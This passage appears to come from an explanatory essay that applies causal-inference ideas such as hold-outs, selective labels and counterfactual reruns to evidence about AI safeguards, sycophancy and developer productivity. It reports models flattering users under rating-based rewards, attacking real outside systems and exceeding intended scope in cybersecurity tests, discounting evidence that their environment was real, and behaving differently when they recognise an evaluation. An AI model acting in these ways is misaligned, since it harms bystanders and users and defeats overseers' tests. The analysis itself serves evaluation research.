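| Why incidents are rare | Harmful attempts per million tasks | Share that would succeed unhindered | Share that safeguards stop | Incidents now | Incidents without safeguards | Incidents if every unhindered attempt would succeed |
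|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is not capable enough | 100 | 1% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Safeguards stop nearly everything | 100 | 100% | 99% | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| The model rarely tries | 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the second developer's count is low because of treatment. If METR is right, Anthropic's position on catastrophic harm is closest to the first row. Removing the safeguards would then change little, so they are mostly not the reason there have been no catastrophes. The record is still a poor guide to the next model, which may be more capable. A college has the same problem when it applies an old dropout model to students who differ from those in its records.

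The break-ins showed, however, that some models already have the skill to cause less severe harms, so safeguards may be part of the reason such incidents are rare among ordinary users. Anthropic expects the behaviour to be unlikely in ordinary use anyway, because ordinary users are not instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

A low count of recorded misuse does not even show that a safeguard is running. In August Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons, and it raised its past risk rating. Any misuse it recorded during those months had not alerted it to the gap.

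The gap was also an accidental hold-out. If investigators can identify misuse without the classifier's flags, they could compare those eleven months with the months before or after to estimate how much misuse the classifier prevents. Otherwise, the comparison would fail for the same reason nobody noticed the gap.

### User ratings as both lesson and test

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

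OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user ratings contributed to sycophancy. After a model has learned from examples of good answers, OpenAI trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

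OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose the main signal gives a balanced answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while user ratings give the balanced answer 5 and the flattering one 7. If the main signal counts for 60% of the total, the balanced answer wins by 6.8 to 5.8. If its share falls to 30%, the flattering answer wins by 6.4 to 5.9. (OpenAI has not published the real weights in its account of the episode.)

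User ratings then helped OpenAI decide whether to release the update. The company ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. In the invented example, such a test would favour flattery by 7 to 5, regardless of how much weight training had given the main signal.

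Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But the A/B test and the standard evaluations looked good, and none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is partly performative, because users rate the answers that the current model gives them, and so each model shapes the ratings available for training the next. If users keep rating agreeable answers highly, a sycophantic model could be stable, since retraining it on ratings of its own answers would reproduce it. OpenAI's account does not document such a loop. It describes one update, which the company withdrew within days. It also gives no measure of how strongly ratings respond to a change in the model, which would be needed to apply the convergence theorems.

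Selective labels also play a part, because only the answers that users choose to rate have ratings. Users who enjoy flattery may be more likely to leave a rating than users bored by flattery, although OpenAI does not identify this as a cause.

The main failure resembles the dropout problem but has a different cause. In the student data, an accurate prediction looks wrong when help keeps the student from dropping out. Nothing falsified the ChatGPT ratings, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. The mistake was to treat their approval as a sufficient measure of good behaviour, and then to check the result by measuring approval again. A college would make a similar mistake if it rewarded advisers for high student satisfaction scores and then used those scores to judge whether advising prevents dropout.

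The A/B test already had a comparison group, chosen without regard to anyone's risk, so a hold-out of untreated users would not have fixed this. The result was misleading because the test measured the wrong outcome. OpenAI needed to measure something that training had not already optimised. It has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

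Safety tests can lose their value in the same way once developers train against them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Keeping some tests out of training partly addresses this problem. Anthropic did this when it studied the reasoning behind the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model discounted evidence that it was on the real internet. It found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced such reasoning on a held-out evaluation. A held-out test stays informative only if developers don't use its results to choose their training methods.

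### Developers who would not work without AI

Widespread use can also make it hard to find people for a comparison group. METR ran a trial between February and June 2025 with experienced programmers who maintain open-source software, and found that tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI tools. It began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. By then, many programmers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part (METR, 2026).

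The trial randomised tasks rather than people. Programmers listed their tasks in advance, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. METR collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the first trial.

| Programmers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
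| Second trial, returning from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the newer figures unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

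Random assignment can't correct for this, because the programmers chose which tasks to submit before METR assigned anything. Suppose AI cuts the time by 10% on 60 of a programmer's tasks and by 60% on another 40, and all 100 would take equally long without it. The true average saving is 30%. A perfectly run trial will show a saving of 22.5% if the programmer withholds half of the 40, and 10% if he withholds all of them.

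Some outcomes also went missing after randomisation. Programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The abandoned tasks were probably the slow ones, so losing them would make work without AI look faster than it was. METR's central estimate is therefore likely to understate the benefit of AI. METR thinks the bias is limited because most programmers and tasks stayed in the trial, but the trial is probably missing the heaviest users of AI, whose results would be among the most interesting.

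METR calls these "selection effects". They closely resemble selective labels, because someone's decision determines whether an outcome is observed. Here the missing outcome is the time a task would take without AI, and the decision is made by the programmers under study rather than by a judge, as in bail. The cause is performative only in a loose sense, since experience with the tools, not a prediction, changed what programmers expected from them and so changed who would join a trial.

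Growing use of AI may not be the only cause. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away some programmers who would otherwise have agreed to work without AI. METR still attributes most of the effect to higher expectations of AI.

Each possible redesign has a drawback. Assigning fixed tasks would stop programmers from withholding their own, but the tasks would no longer be their real work. Randomising programmers instead of tasks would also remove some of the task selection, but more people would refuse to take part, because half the participants would have to give up AI entirely, and the estimate of the effect would be less precise. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. Tests in which AI agents work alone need no volunteers, but they measure what the agents can do, not how much time a programmer saves.

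### Running the model again

A developer with a saved transcript can restart a model from any point in it, with and without a safeguard, and compare the results. The developer can therefore observe both Y(0) and Y(1) for the same case, which is impossible with a student.

It can also repeat each version many times. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so running the same version again may give a different result. Twenty runs give an estimate of how likely a failure was, while a college learns only whether a student with a 50% risk left.

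Anthropic used this method to investigate the cybersecurity incidents. In one, an unreleased research model attacked outside systems, identified them as real from the evidence, and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in that transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs, so the reassuring outcome of the original run may have been luck.

The researchers also edited the transcript before restarting the model. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 mostly continued when they made it clearer that its environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much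 more likely than the original to conclude that the system was real, which suggests that the problem was how the model interpreted evidence while pursuing its task.

Outside evaluators can also run models without safeguards if the developer gives them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards disabled. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 11% to 35%. Records from a product with its safeguards on could not have supplied this figure. Tests without safeguards can also help estimate how often harmful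 attempts would succeed if nothing stopped them, which a low incident count does not show.

Running a model without safeguards can harm people, just as withholding help from students can. AISI deliberately enabled internet access in the Mythos 5 tests, and the people affected had not agreed to take part. Enabling access was routine at AISI then but is no longer standard. A fully simulated environment avoids this harm but makes the test less like real use.

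### What a rerun leaves out

A developer can rerun the model's side of a conversation but not the user's. Suppose a safeguard blocks a request and the user then asks for something else. If the developer reruns the conversation with the safeguard off, the model answers the first request, and the user's recorded reply no longer makes sense. The developer can compare the model's two first answers but can't observe how the user would have replied to the new one, just as a school can't observe how a student it helped would have done without help. Simulating the user with another model solves this only if the simulated replies match what a real person would say.

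Safeguards also affect which requests people make. Someone who expects a refusal may never ask, so rerunning every saved conversation with the safeguards off would still understate how much misuse they prevent. Other users may rely on the safeguards and delegate riskier work than they otherwise would. These changes in the number of requests of each kind are part of the safeguards' effect, but transcripts collected under one policy can't show what people would request under another.

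Some effects on users take weeks or months to appear. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Running old prompts through the sycophantic model could show whether its answers were flattering, but not whether users who received such answers every day came to depend on them emotionally. A trial that gave different users different models for several months could measure this, but it would raise the same ethical problem as withholding help from students.

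The model may also behave differently in a test. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing about 30% of the time, and in every case they acted only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for real systems. A model may act worse than it would in reality if it recognises that it is in a harmless simulation, or better if it recognises that it is being examined. One limitation listed in the August *Risk Report* is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic thinks.

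A student's outcome depends on whether the student gets help, while a language model's depends both on whether safeguards are on and on whether the setting is a test. The model therefore has four potential outcomes, written Y(safeguards, setting). Ordinary use provides Y(on, real) and a rerun provides Y(off, test), but the developer usually wants Y(off, real), which neither provides. If the difference between test and real settings were the same for every model, a fall from 80% to 30% would still indicate real improvement. Feng and colleagues made the same kind of assumption when they used untreated patients to monitor hospital models. But new training can change how a model responds to signs of a test, so a developer can't assume the difference is constant.

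Finally, a developer has to choose which transcripts to rerun. If it picks only those that a monitor flagged, it can learn what its safeguards do in those cases, but the failures that the monitor missed will still be missing from its data. Anthropic could have rerun Claude Haiku 4.5 on the Philadelphia tip page at any time after 18 July, but until 28 September it had no reason to pick that transcript over hundreds of millions of others.
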